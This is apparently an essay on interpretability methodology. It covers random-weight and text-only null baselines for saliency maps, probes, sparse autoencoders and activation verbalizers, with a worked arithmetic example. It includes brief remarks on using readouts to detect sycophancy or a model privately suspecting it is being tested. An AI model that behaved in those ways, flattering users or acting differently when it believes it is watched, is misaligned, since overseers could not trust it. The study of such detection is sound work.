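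Their "smooth" version of the check reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing maps. This worsened the gradient methods' results the most, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, but the gap between the best and worst methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM for VGG-16.

The "efficient" version drops the comparison between maps. It measures how disordered a map is by sorting its values into 100 bins and calculating the entropy ξ = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of values in bin *i*. The score is the relative rise in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

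(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

Guided Backprop ranked above the plain gradient on this score, which reverses the original result. But maps of random numbers, which should rank last, didn't always do so. The score also can't detect a change that leaves the spread of values the same, so two completely different maps could count as the same.

Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of each version of the check by testing whether its scores stayed stable under tiny disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original check got between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on the setting, and the efficient one got between 0.55 and 0.74, a modest improvement. Every method they tested responded to randomization to some extent, so all of them pass if the only requirement is that the map changes.

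Researchers still use the check, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' results, and reports the similarity after randomizing every layer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes the check only as a complementary diagnostic. Randomizing the last three layers left the maps from one method in the paper, SplitLRP, almost unchanged (a rank correlation of about 1.00). In the years after 2018, this result might have been enough to reject the method, but now it is a reason to find out which layers the map depends on.

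### Applying this to decoded reasoning

Passing a randomization check is necessary but not sufficient, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts it for saliency methods. If a readout finds the same trace in a copy of the model with random weights, the trace can't be evidence of anything the model learned. But a readout that produced random numbers would also pass, because its traces for the two models would differ.

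Decoded reasoning has an advantage here because many datasets supply gold traces. A researcher can score both readouts against the gold trace, and the difference is the margin over the null. A readout of random numbers would score badly both times, so its margin would be near zero. Even a large margin shows only that training made some difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues) calls correcting this kind of artefact "a low bar".

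Similarity measures can mislead in either direction. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, one kind of map was compared before and after randomization. The top tenth of the patches had an overlap of 0.109, when chance would give 0.10, yet the maps' cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values. Comparisons of verbalizer outputs probably have the same problem, since two fluent descriptions of an arithmetic problem will share most of their words even if every number differs. Counting correct steps would be safer.

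The input can also inflate similarity, as it did with Integrated Gradients. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which covers weather models, checks for this by comparing the trained model's explanation with a randomized model's, then comparing each with the input itself. For Carmen, this would mean also counting how many numbers in each trace come straight from her question.

Finally, the randomization has to destroy the property that the claim is about. In an ordinary language model, an activation at layer 6 depends only on the embeddings and the first six layers, so randomizing later layers wouldn't change a probe's result there, even if the probe were reading real reasoning. The logit lens has the opposite problem when someone randomizes the output layer, because that layer is part of the lens. Any trace would become gibberish, and the readout would pass the test automatically. A drop in the model's accuracy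 doesn't confirm that the randomization destroyed the relevant property, either. With random weights near the top, a model could stop answering 70 while its lower layers still computed 30 and 40.

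## Random weights as a null for language-model readouts

The randomized-weight null for a language model works much like the saliency check, except that many language-model readouts are themselves trained. A gradient map is a fixed calculation, but a trained probe can exploit any consistent pattern in the activations, and random networks produce many such patterns.

### How to run the test

1. Choose which weights to randomize. This depends on the claim, and the next part goes through the options.
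2. Keep the numbers at a realistic scale. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, drew each new weight matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. On several measures, these networks resembled the trained model more than the original untrained network did, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights. Matching the weights doesn't guarantee matching activations, so it is worth checking the size of those too.
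3. Refit the readout from scratch on every random network, with the same data and settings. A probe fitted to the trained model would fail on a random one just because the directions had changed. If the researcher reports the best of 12 layers for the trained model, each random network should get its best of 12 as well.
4. Repeat this with many random networks. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that transformers with random weights already favour certain tokens, and that the preferences depend on the random seed. A logit lens on a single random network might show 30 everywhere, or never.
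5. Report the margin over the null, along with how often a random network matched the trained one.

For the last step, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple formula. If T is the readout's score and B is the number of random networks,

p = (1 + number of random networks with T ≥ T_trained) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If that network were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. The test is valid for any B, but a small B can't produce strong evidence.

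A p-value doesn't give the size of the difference, so the margin matters as well. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, built the null into their score:

S = (F_model − F_random) / (1 − F_random)

In one study, GPT-2 was fine-tuned to find the *k*-th smallest of 16 numbers, and a simple classifier was then used to identify the *k* smallest numbers from the model's attention weights (how much the last position draws on each earlier one). For *k* = 2, the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.49 for a GPT-2 with random weights and 0.97 for the fine-tuned one, which is 94% of the possible improvement over the random network. The classifier did much worse at finding the useful statements in logic puzzles given to the language model LLaMA. With 24 statements in the puzzle, it achieved only 9% of the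 possible improvement over a random network, although LLaMA got 86% of the answers right.

For the Carmen problem, a researcher could keep the Coconut model's embeddings and output layer but randomize the layers in between. The random model would feed its own vectors back in, and the researcher would search for gold traces with the same top-ten rule. The researcher would need to score both models on the same problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe reported many of their results only for problems answered correctly, and a random model would answer almost none correctly.

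### Which weights to randomize

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network random | The architecture and the input text | Does the score require any training? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the model learned about individual tokens | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One random layer | Everything learned elsewhere | Does the readout depend on what this layer learned? |
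| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Does the readout depend on particular directions? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | Did the decoded steps appear along with the ability? |

Keeping the trained embeddings makes the null harder to beat. A trained embedding for "Paris" may already carry information about France, so a probe that finds France several layers later may not have found anything those layers computed.

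Randomizing one layer, which must come before the activations the readout uses, gives a more specific result but one that is harder to interpret. Later layers then receive input unlike any they received in training, so a lower score may reflect general disruption rather than the loss of one particular step.

As before, rotation works as a null for the logit lens but not for a retrained probe. Unlike rotation, random projection removes information. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compressed each activation into 64 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, then retrained the probe. The paper treats this as a test of how much information remains after compression, not as a chance baseline, because the 64 numbers still come from the original activation.

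Partly trained checkpoints are probably the most useful option for claims about reasoning, since a checkpoint may handle language well and still be unable to do the task. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) used linear probes to test whether successive stages of learning correspond to deeper levels of a hidden grammatical tree. If someone did the same with Coconut and the lens showed 30 and 40 for Carmen long before the model could solve such problems, the lens would probably be picking up something simpler than the solution. This only works if the developer saved the checkpoints.

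### Three probing experiments

Méloux and colleagues ran the test on three ordinary probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. The results differed a lot.

The first task was to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDb dataset. They averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer, using ten-fold cross-validation (training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the rest, and rotating). Every layer beat guessing, but none significantly beat the random networks. A random network still gives "wonderful" and "dull" their own consistent vectors, so a probe can probably learn which words go with good reviews without BERT's training. The gap between BERT and the random networks did grow in the later layers, so the results don't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

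The second task was to label words by part of speech, such as noun or verb, in 500 sentences. The probes were most accurate on BERT's middle layers, the only layers where they beat the null. Even there, they beat the null by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

For the third, they averaged the activations of Pythia-160m over the tokens of place names and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers also published the untrained versions. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for) of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and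 by the last layer they were about 25 standard deviations above the null.

That last figure is large partly because the random networks differed so little from one another that even a small improvement in R² can be many standard deviations. The experiment is equally good evidence that training added some geographical structure and that much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings. Someone who compared the last layer only with random guessing would have credited the model's layers with everything the probe found.

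### Why random layers keep so much of the input

Multiplying by a random matrix scrambles an activation but rarely destroys information. Suppose a probe multiplies an activation *x* by a vector *v* to get the right answer, and a random layer replaces *x* with *y* = *Wx*. If *W* has an inverse, which a random square matrix almost certainly does, then

*vx* = (*vW*⁻¹)*y*

so a probe retrained on *y* can learn *vW*⁻¹ and give the same answers as before. Real layers are more complicated because they mix positions and apply non-linear functions, but their skip connections also let much of the signal through unchanged.

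Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a more general result. In a transformer with random weights, two different prompts almost surely (with probability one) produce different final activations at the last token. For two prompts *s* and *s*′, they consider the squared distance between these activations as a function of the weights θ:

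*h*(θ) = ‖*r*(*s*; θ) − *r*(*s*′; θ)‖²

With common smooth components, *h* is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of weights almost surely misses. *h* isn't zero everywhere, because some weights make the last position attend to the first token where the prompts differ. There is also a proof that ordinary training preserves this property. In billions of comparisons on six trained models, no two prompts had the same activation.

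The theorem guarantees that the information is there, but not that a linear probe can find it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) measured this gap in four trained models. For each of 137 numbers in word problems, it used ten copies of the question that differed only in that number's last digit. After the average activation of the ten copies was subtracted, a probe at the last token of the prompt identified the digit with an average accuracy of at least 79% in every model. The accuracy of a standard probe, which is given one prompt at a time, was only 12% to 27%, compared with 10% for guessing.

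A random network's score depends on how easily the probe can extract the property from the input, which varies greatly from task to task. Researchers therefore have to measure the null for each readout rather than assume it is near chance.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to split activations into understandable parts. It approximates each activation as a sum

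*x* ≈ Σ *zᵢdᵢ*

where each *dᵢ* is a learned direction and all but a few of the *zᵢ* are zero. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction. There are many more directions than there are numbers in the activation, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single concept, such as legal language or a person's surname. Each *zᵢ* is called a latent (not to be confused with a latent thought).

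Heap and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Only the transformers were random, while the autoencoders were trained normally on 100 million tokens of text. Most had 64 times as many latents as the activation has numbers, with 32 active at a time. The comparison covered five versions of each transformer:

- the trained model
- one with every weight randomized
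- one with random layers but trained embeddings
- the original model before any training
- a control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared

They scored the latents with a common automated method. A language model reads passages where a latent is active and writes an explanation, such as "the colour black". It is then given passages with certain words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on those words. The score, AUROC, is 1 for perfect judgement and 0.5 for guessing.

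For the largest model, the explanation scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between the two versions was wider for the smallest model. Measures of reconstruction quality were also often similar for both versions. A high explanation score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the transformer learned to compute.

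Most of the random networks' latents seem to have responded to single tokens. In one fully random network, a latent at layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". The language model explained it as a word for people or entities with authority over something. In the trained model, by contrast, a latent at layer 8 was active on both "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

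Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent, calculated from the share of its activity that falls on each token. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. High entropy alone is not enough to distinguish a trained model, because the control's latents also had high entropy, with activity scattered over unrelated tokens. Only the trained models had latents whose activity was spread over many tokens and that still had good explanations.

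The scores are probably similar because text itself has the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders are designed to extract. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a word usually relates to a concept. If an activation is a mixture *x* = *Dz* of a few active features *z*, then a random layer's output *Wx* = (*WD*)*z* is a mixture of the same features in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random networks can make their input look sparser than it was, but they leave open which effect matters more. They cite earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a fork, may not be sparse the way word meanings are.

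This result doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, and Heap and colleagues say so. They tested one family of models and mostly looked at averages over 100 latents per autoencoder. But researchers often report these averages.

### How much data the probe gets

This problem with untrained language networks arose before transformers became dominant. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained classifiers on the activations of LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The classifiers predicted parts of speech and "supertags", which describe a word's grammatical role in more detail. Classifiers trained on an untrained LSTM's activations came surprisingly close to those trained on the best trained LSTM's, but only when they had plenty of examples.

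| Task and share of classifier data | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM | Each word's most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 93.8% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 79.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| Supertags, 100% | 85.4% | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.0% | 83.9% | 62.3% |

With all the data, the margin for parts of speech was about 3 percentage points. With 1% of the data, the margin was 15 points, and the untrained network did worse than a baseline that gives each word its most common tag.

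Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the classifier could recover the neighbouring words from an untrained network's activations and memorize which tags go with which combinations of words. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify the neighbouring words. The classifiers did better with activations from the untrained LSTMs than with those from any trained one, which supports their explanation.

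The margin over a random network therefore depends on the classifier and the amount of data as well as on the trained model, so researchers should ideally report it for several data sizes. The untrained LSTMs also had higher part-of-speech accuracy in their first layer than in their second, like most of the trained ones. A pattern across layers can come from the architecture, so researchers should compare it with the pattern in random networks before treating it as a sequence of learned steps.

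### Whether the null is too easy

A random network can't do arithmetic, so a readout of arithmetic might be bound to beat it. This is a fair objection when the readout succeeds, because training might have taught the model only which numbers are common in such problems.

A network with some training but without the relevant ability is a tougher comparison than random weights. Hou and colleagues included GPT-2 before fine-tuning as such a comparison. It never found the *k*-th smallest number, yet its attention weights scored up to 26% on their scale for identifying the *k* smallest, so a little of the readout's success came from general language training. The fine-tuned models scored 77% to 94%, so the tougher null wouldn't have changed the conclusion here.

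Shalev Merin built an even more specific null for arithmetic, because a network might mix two numbers together without calculating anything useful from them. In Qwen2.5-7B, just before the model wrote the result of a small sum, probes could read four arbitrary functions of the two digits with 99% to 100% accuracy, about as well as they could read the digits' sum and difference. Reading the right answer from an activation is poor evidence of addition if a probe can also read almost any other function of the same digits from it.

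A better test is whether the decoded value follows the operation, with the sum easier to read in addition problems and the difference easier to read in subtraction problems. Shalev Merin generated artificial activations that contained copies of the inputs and a generic mixture of them, but no calculated value. In an early version of the test, these activations scored as high as 0.14, while Ouro-1.4B, the model under study, scored 0.157. Comparing Ouro's score with zero would have made it look much more convincing than it was. After Shalev Merin revised the statistic and set a threshold from 420 sets of artificial activations, Ouro passed narrowly.

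Random weights are still useful as a first test. The sentiment probes failed to beat them, even though a BERT with random weights has learned nothing about film reviews.

### Whether the null is too harsh

The opposite objection is that a trained network may contain the information even if a probe can recover it equally well from a random network. Méloux and colleagues make this point about their own part-of-speech results. The layers that failed to beat the null still contain part-of-speech information, because the token embeddings carry much of it and it survives random layers too. The trained model might use that information. If a probe could recover Carmen's 10 and 3 from a random network, the trained model could still be using them to work out 30.

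This objection is correct but applies only to some claims. A tie with random networks removes the evidence for "the model learned to compute this", because the readout would have given the same result without any learning, but it doesn't refute "the information is readable here". Méloux and colleagues therefore focus on the increase over the random networks, and suggest trying a target that a linear probe can't get from the tokens. For decoded reasoning, an intermediate result that requires combining several numbers is a better target than a number in the question.

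Failing to reach significance doesn't prove that a layer performs no better than the null. With 100 random networks, a layer misses the usual 5% threshold when five of them match its score, even if it beats the other 95. The sentiment experiment used only 1,000 sentences, and a larger sample might have separated BERT's later layers from the null. Reporting the margin over the null with a range of uncertainty is more informative than reporting only whether the readout reached significance.

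The margin can even be negative for information that a trained model has good reason to use. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, untrained LSTMs retained more information about neighbouring words than trained ones did, but the trained ones were better at grammar. Training had presumably replaced some detail about the exact words with a more useful summary of them.

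## Predicting the decoded reasoning from the prompt alone

A readout that beats random networks depends on something the model learned, but it may still be no more accurate than a prediction made from the question alone. Carmen's problem has one natural solution, so a verbalizer that writes 30, 40, 70 gets a perfect score whether it decoded the steps from the model or solved the problem itself.

The null model is an input-only predictor, which predicts the readout from the prompt text without using activations. This comparison is difficult in theory because activations never contain more information than the prompt, so a good enough predictor will always match the readout from activations.

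### Why activations add no information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument about BERT and grammar. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the label (a word's part of speech, say), R is the activation, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no calculation on some data can add information about T. BERT calculates its activations from the sentence S and nothing else, so they can't contain more information about T than S does. If every sentence also produces different activations, someone could in principle turn the activations back into the sentence, and the same inequality then applies in the other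 direction. The two amounts must be equal:

I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that activations are unique to each input. Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved a theorem that supports this assumption for transformer language models. They also built an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs the exact input text from hidden activations.

For Carmen, T is the trace and S is the question. Anything the Coconut model's latent thoughts reveal about the trace is already in the question, even though the model goes through several of them, because it makes no random choices in latent mode. Each vector follows from the question and the weights. (An ordinary model that writes as it goes does choose words at random, so for a readout taken partway through, the input has to include everything the model has written so far.)

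Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would give insights only into language, not into the representations. But their measurements show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, on parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT's activations can't contain less information than the word alone, yet the estimate for BERT was lower than the one for fastText in six of the languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. The probes hadn't had enough data to extract all of the information. A probe's measurement therefore depends on how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues called on other researchers to define "ease of extraction" properly.

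### Measuring what the activations make easier

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and decrypted versions contain the same information about the document's topic, because mutual information allows for unlimited computation, including breaking the code. But a reader without the key can only use the decrypted version. A network's layers may similarly make a property easier to read.

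They therefore use V-information, a theory of usable information from earlier work by Xu and colleagues, which counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract. The family might be all linear classifiers, or all fine-tuned versions of one language model. For a prompt *x*, activations *h* and a correct trace *t*, the gain from the activations is

G = average of [ log₂ *q*(*t* | *x*, *h*) − log₂ *q*(*t* | *x*) ]

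Let *q*(*t* | *x*) be the probability that a text-only predictor gives to the correct trace, and *q*(*t* | *x*, *h*) the probability from a predictor of the same family that also receives the activations. If the activations raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. Activations can also lower the probability, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 counts as −1 bit. If three problems show the first change and one shows the second, the average gain is about 0.26 bits. The researcher should calculate this average on problems that neither predictor trained on.

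With perfect predictors, G would be zero. With real ones, it has a simple interpretation. A predictor's average loss is the uncertainty that nobody could remove plus its own shortfall, the extra bits it loses by assigning the wrong probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The unavoidable uncertainty is the same with and without activations, so it cancels:

G = shortfall of the text-only predictor − shortfall of the predictor with activations

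G can therefore be large either because the activations make the trace much easier to find or because the researcher built a poor text-only predictor, and readers cannot tell which from G alone.

The gain also depends on the family of predictors. If they are classifiers that only count words, Carmen's activations might give a large gain, because counting words doesn't help multiply 10 by 3. If they are modern language models, the gain will be close to zero, because the text-only model already assigns nearly all the probability to 30, 40, 70. Both results would be correct, so researchers need to report what the predictors could do.

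The probe on the activations and the baseline probe should both receive the prompt. Researchers have often trained one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, then subtracted the scores. Hewitt and colleagues show that this can miss information found only in the activations. For example, a representation might contain only the parts of speech that a word's identity leaves open, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. A probe on that representation would score below the baseline because most words aren't ambiguous, even though the representation holds exactly what the baseline lacks. Conditional probing avoids this by training one probe on the baseline joined to the activations and the other on the baseline joined to zeros.

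They tried both methods on ELMo, an older network with two layers above its word embeddings. Plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the embeddings for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent drop from the first layer to the second was therefore a loss of information that the embeddings already supplied.

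The same thing could happen with reasoning. An activation that revealed only whether the model was about to add or subtract would be a poor basis for reconstructing a whole trace on its own, but it would be very useful to someone who already had the question. The equivalent of conditional probing for a verbalizer is to train the same language model twice, once on prompts with activations and once on prompts with blank vectors.

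### Verbalizers against the bare prompt

Li and colleagues found the tie between a verbalizer and an ordinary model through a simpler comparison. They tested two kinds of verbalizer, each a copy of the target model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes the copy to answer questions about the activations at every position of one layer. Patchscopes needs no training and inserts a single token's activation into the copy while it processes a question. The input-only predictor was the same model without special training, and it received the original text followed by the question.

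The table gives the share of correct answers with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Question | Original prompt, no activations | LIT | Patchscopes | Prompt rebuilt from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
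| A star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

With a second model, Ministral 8B, the bare prompt did better than either verbalizer (0.68, against 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes). Patchscopes scored this low even though the activation was inserted at each layer in turn and the answer was accepted if it appeared in any of the outputs.

With Llama, LIT beat the bare prompt by a statistically significant margin on both athlete questions. The activations might have contributed to this, but the scoring also favoured LIT because an answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens. LIT had been trained to answer directly, while the untrained model tends to be wordy.

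The last column shows text inversion. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama, which did as well as LIT on average. Reconstruction from a single token's activation was much less accurate, and the best version averaged about 0.31. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, but only about 0.10 when it was restricted to layer 15 and a single insertion point.

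A verbalizer could therefore earn the same score as LIT by reconstructing the prompt internally, so the benchmark can't establish that LIT does anything more. This doesn't prove that LIT works that way. The benchmark's questions can be answered without what Li and colleagues call privileged information, which someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

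The full prompt and the reconstructed prompt are baselines for different claims. An overseer normally has the prompt, so a readout has to outperform predictions from the full prompt to give the overseer anything new. Reconstructing the prompt by text inversion is better for testing whether the readout used anything beyond the text that survives in the activations it received. A verbalizer given one activation near the end of Carmen's question could easily outperform predictions from the text recoverable from that activation and still do worse than predictions from the whole question.

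### Text inversion in activation oracles

Activation oracles are especially vulnerable to text inversion because they are partly trained to predict the tokens before or after a given stretch of activations, which teaches them to recover nearby text. If the text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have only recovered the topic from the surrounding words.

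*Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to fix this in the training data. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits a piece of the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the original question-and-answer data with these questions raised the oracle's score on the paper's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. This was the largest improvement from any of the paper's changes.

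The method relies on Sonnet's judgement of what is hard to guess. A strong reader can often tell where an argument is going, so researchers still have to test how well a text-only model answers the questions.

The paper includes one comparison of this kind. The researchers asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning and graded the answers out of 5. The original oracle averaged 1.26 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it answered from the full text. This is some evidence that the activations helped, although the oracle was trained to answer such questions and the text-only model was not. The result also shows how much an oracle's score depends on the number of activations it receives, so one failure against a text baseline doesn't mean much if the oracle received only one token's activation.

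Comparing an oracle with a text-only predictor by accuracy alone can make the oracle too easy to beat. Oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and its AUROC was 0.83.

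### Whether readouts help to predict behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far of whether activations add any information beyond the text. They asked whether a readout helps someone predict how a model's behaviour would change with a different prompt.

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) first collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt and collects new responses to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that contained the function randomNum(max, min), and got the range of the function's output wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When Claude renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, without changing what the code did, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

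Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded the cases in between. A predictor read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, a verbalizer trained to describe an activation in free text. The AUROC scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma were as follows.

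| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and the number of positions the predictor could inspect, and had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings. None of this improved the results, and neither did switching the target to Qwen3-8B.

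The tools' outputs did contain some information. On a subset of 952 claims, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained a clue supporting the claim in 47% of the true cases and 30% of the false ones. Used alone, these clues predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60, modestly better than guessing. But the conversation alone gave 0.77, and adding the clues raised that by only 0.001. As in conditional probing, the comparison shows that nearly all of the information in the clues was already available from the conversation.

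Some clues made Opus's predictions worse. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus concluded that changing the default would make no difference. With only the conversation to go on, Opus had noticed the default and correctly predicted that changing it would make a difference.

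The design favours reading the prompt, because each cause in the dataset can be removed by editing the prompt, so a careful reader always has a chance of spotting it. The tools were also read-only, and nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could score. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the test is a proxy, since anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead of predicting its effect. They argue that failure on it is a bad sign for harder questions that researchers can't check, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. Their argument seems reasonable for claims that a readout is useful, but failure on this test is weaker evidence about whether activations contain intermediate steps, because the predictors never had to name any.

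Karvonen and colleagues also used an input-only predictor to test another defence of these tools, that they suggest hypotheses nobody would have thought of. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour, described only the behaviour to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked for five guesses. For each behaviour and each model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are not many, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, but it would be very easy to run the same test on other claims of discovery.

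### Building a text-only predictor that is hard to beat

The most common text baseline is a classifier that counts words, often giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere (TF-IDF). It takes seconds to train and catches crude shortcuts. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used one to check probes that identify the kind of operation in each stretch of written reasoning. The probes did better overall in all three models, but word counts did slightly better at recognizing when a model was breaking a problem into parts, because models use stock phrases when they do this.

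*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* applied the same control to probes for features of a story, such as whether a character acted intentionally. The control used the same data splits and type of classifier as the probes. The probes outperformed it across most layers in three of five models, and less consistently in the two smallest. But the control received only the story, while the probes used activations from after the model had written out its reasoning. If that reasoning described the character's action as intentional, the probes could detect this but the control couldn't. A text-only predictor should be given all the text up to the position where the activations are read.

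Word counts are also a weak baseline for claims about reasoning, since they ignore word order and can't be used to do arithmetic. If the readout is an 8-billion-parameter verbalizer, the text-only predictor should start from the same model. It should also be allowed to reason in writing before it answers, because the baseline tests whether the trace can be inferred from the prompt, even if that takes several steps. Otherwise the verbalizer could outperform it merely because the target model had already done some of the arithmetic.

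However, a large model with no training on the task can predict worse than a simple trained classifier. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, checked whether the wording of its test questions gave away the labels. GPT-4.1 mini, with no training on the task, did not score far above chance, while simple word-count classifiers trained on labelled questions reached an AUROC of up to 0.97. Testing only the language model would have missed a nearly complete leak. The two predictors therefore need the same training examples as well as the same starting model. The comparison by Li and colleagues didn't meet this standard because their text-only model had no extra training, but its tie with LIT is more damaging to LIT given that disadvantage.

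Another experiment by Karvonen and colleagues is a good example of a fair comparison. It tested whether a model has special access to its own internal state when it predicts its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on 23,944 examples of how Qwen3-8B behaves, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same examples with the same settings. Then they repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. If they had compared the trained Qwen with an untrained Llama, they would probably have found a large advantage for Qwen and might have mistaken it for introspection.

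The text-only predictor has to get as much tuning as the probe, just as a random-network baseline does. If the researcher picks the probe's best layer out of 30, they should also pick the predictor's best setting out of 30, and make both choices on data kept apart from the final test.

Any crude facts about the question that might predict the result are also worth including. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on hidden states to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. One baseline used the question's category, which largely reflects its difficulty. The hidden-state probes beat the strongest baseline by 2.4 percentage points over all the questions but did 2.5 points worse on obscure ones. Scores varied by 3 to 6 points between splits of the data, so neither difference means much.

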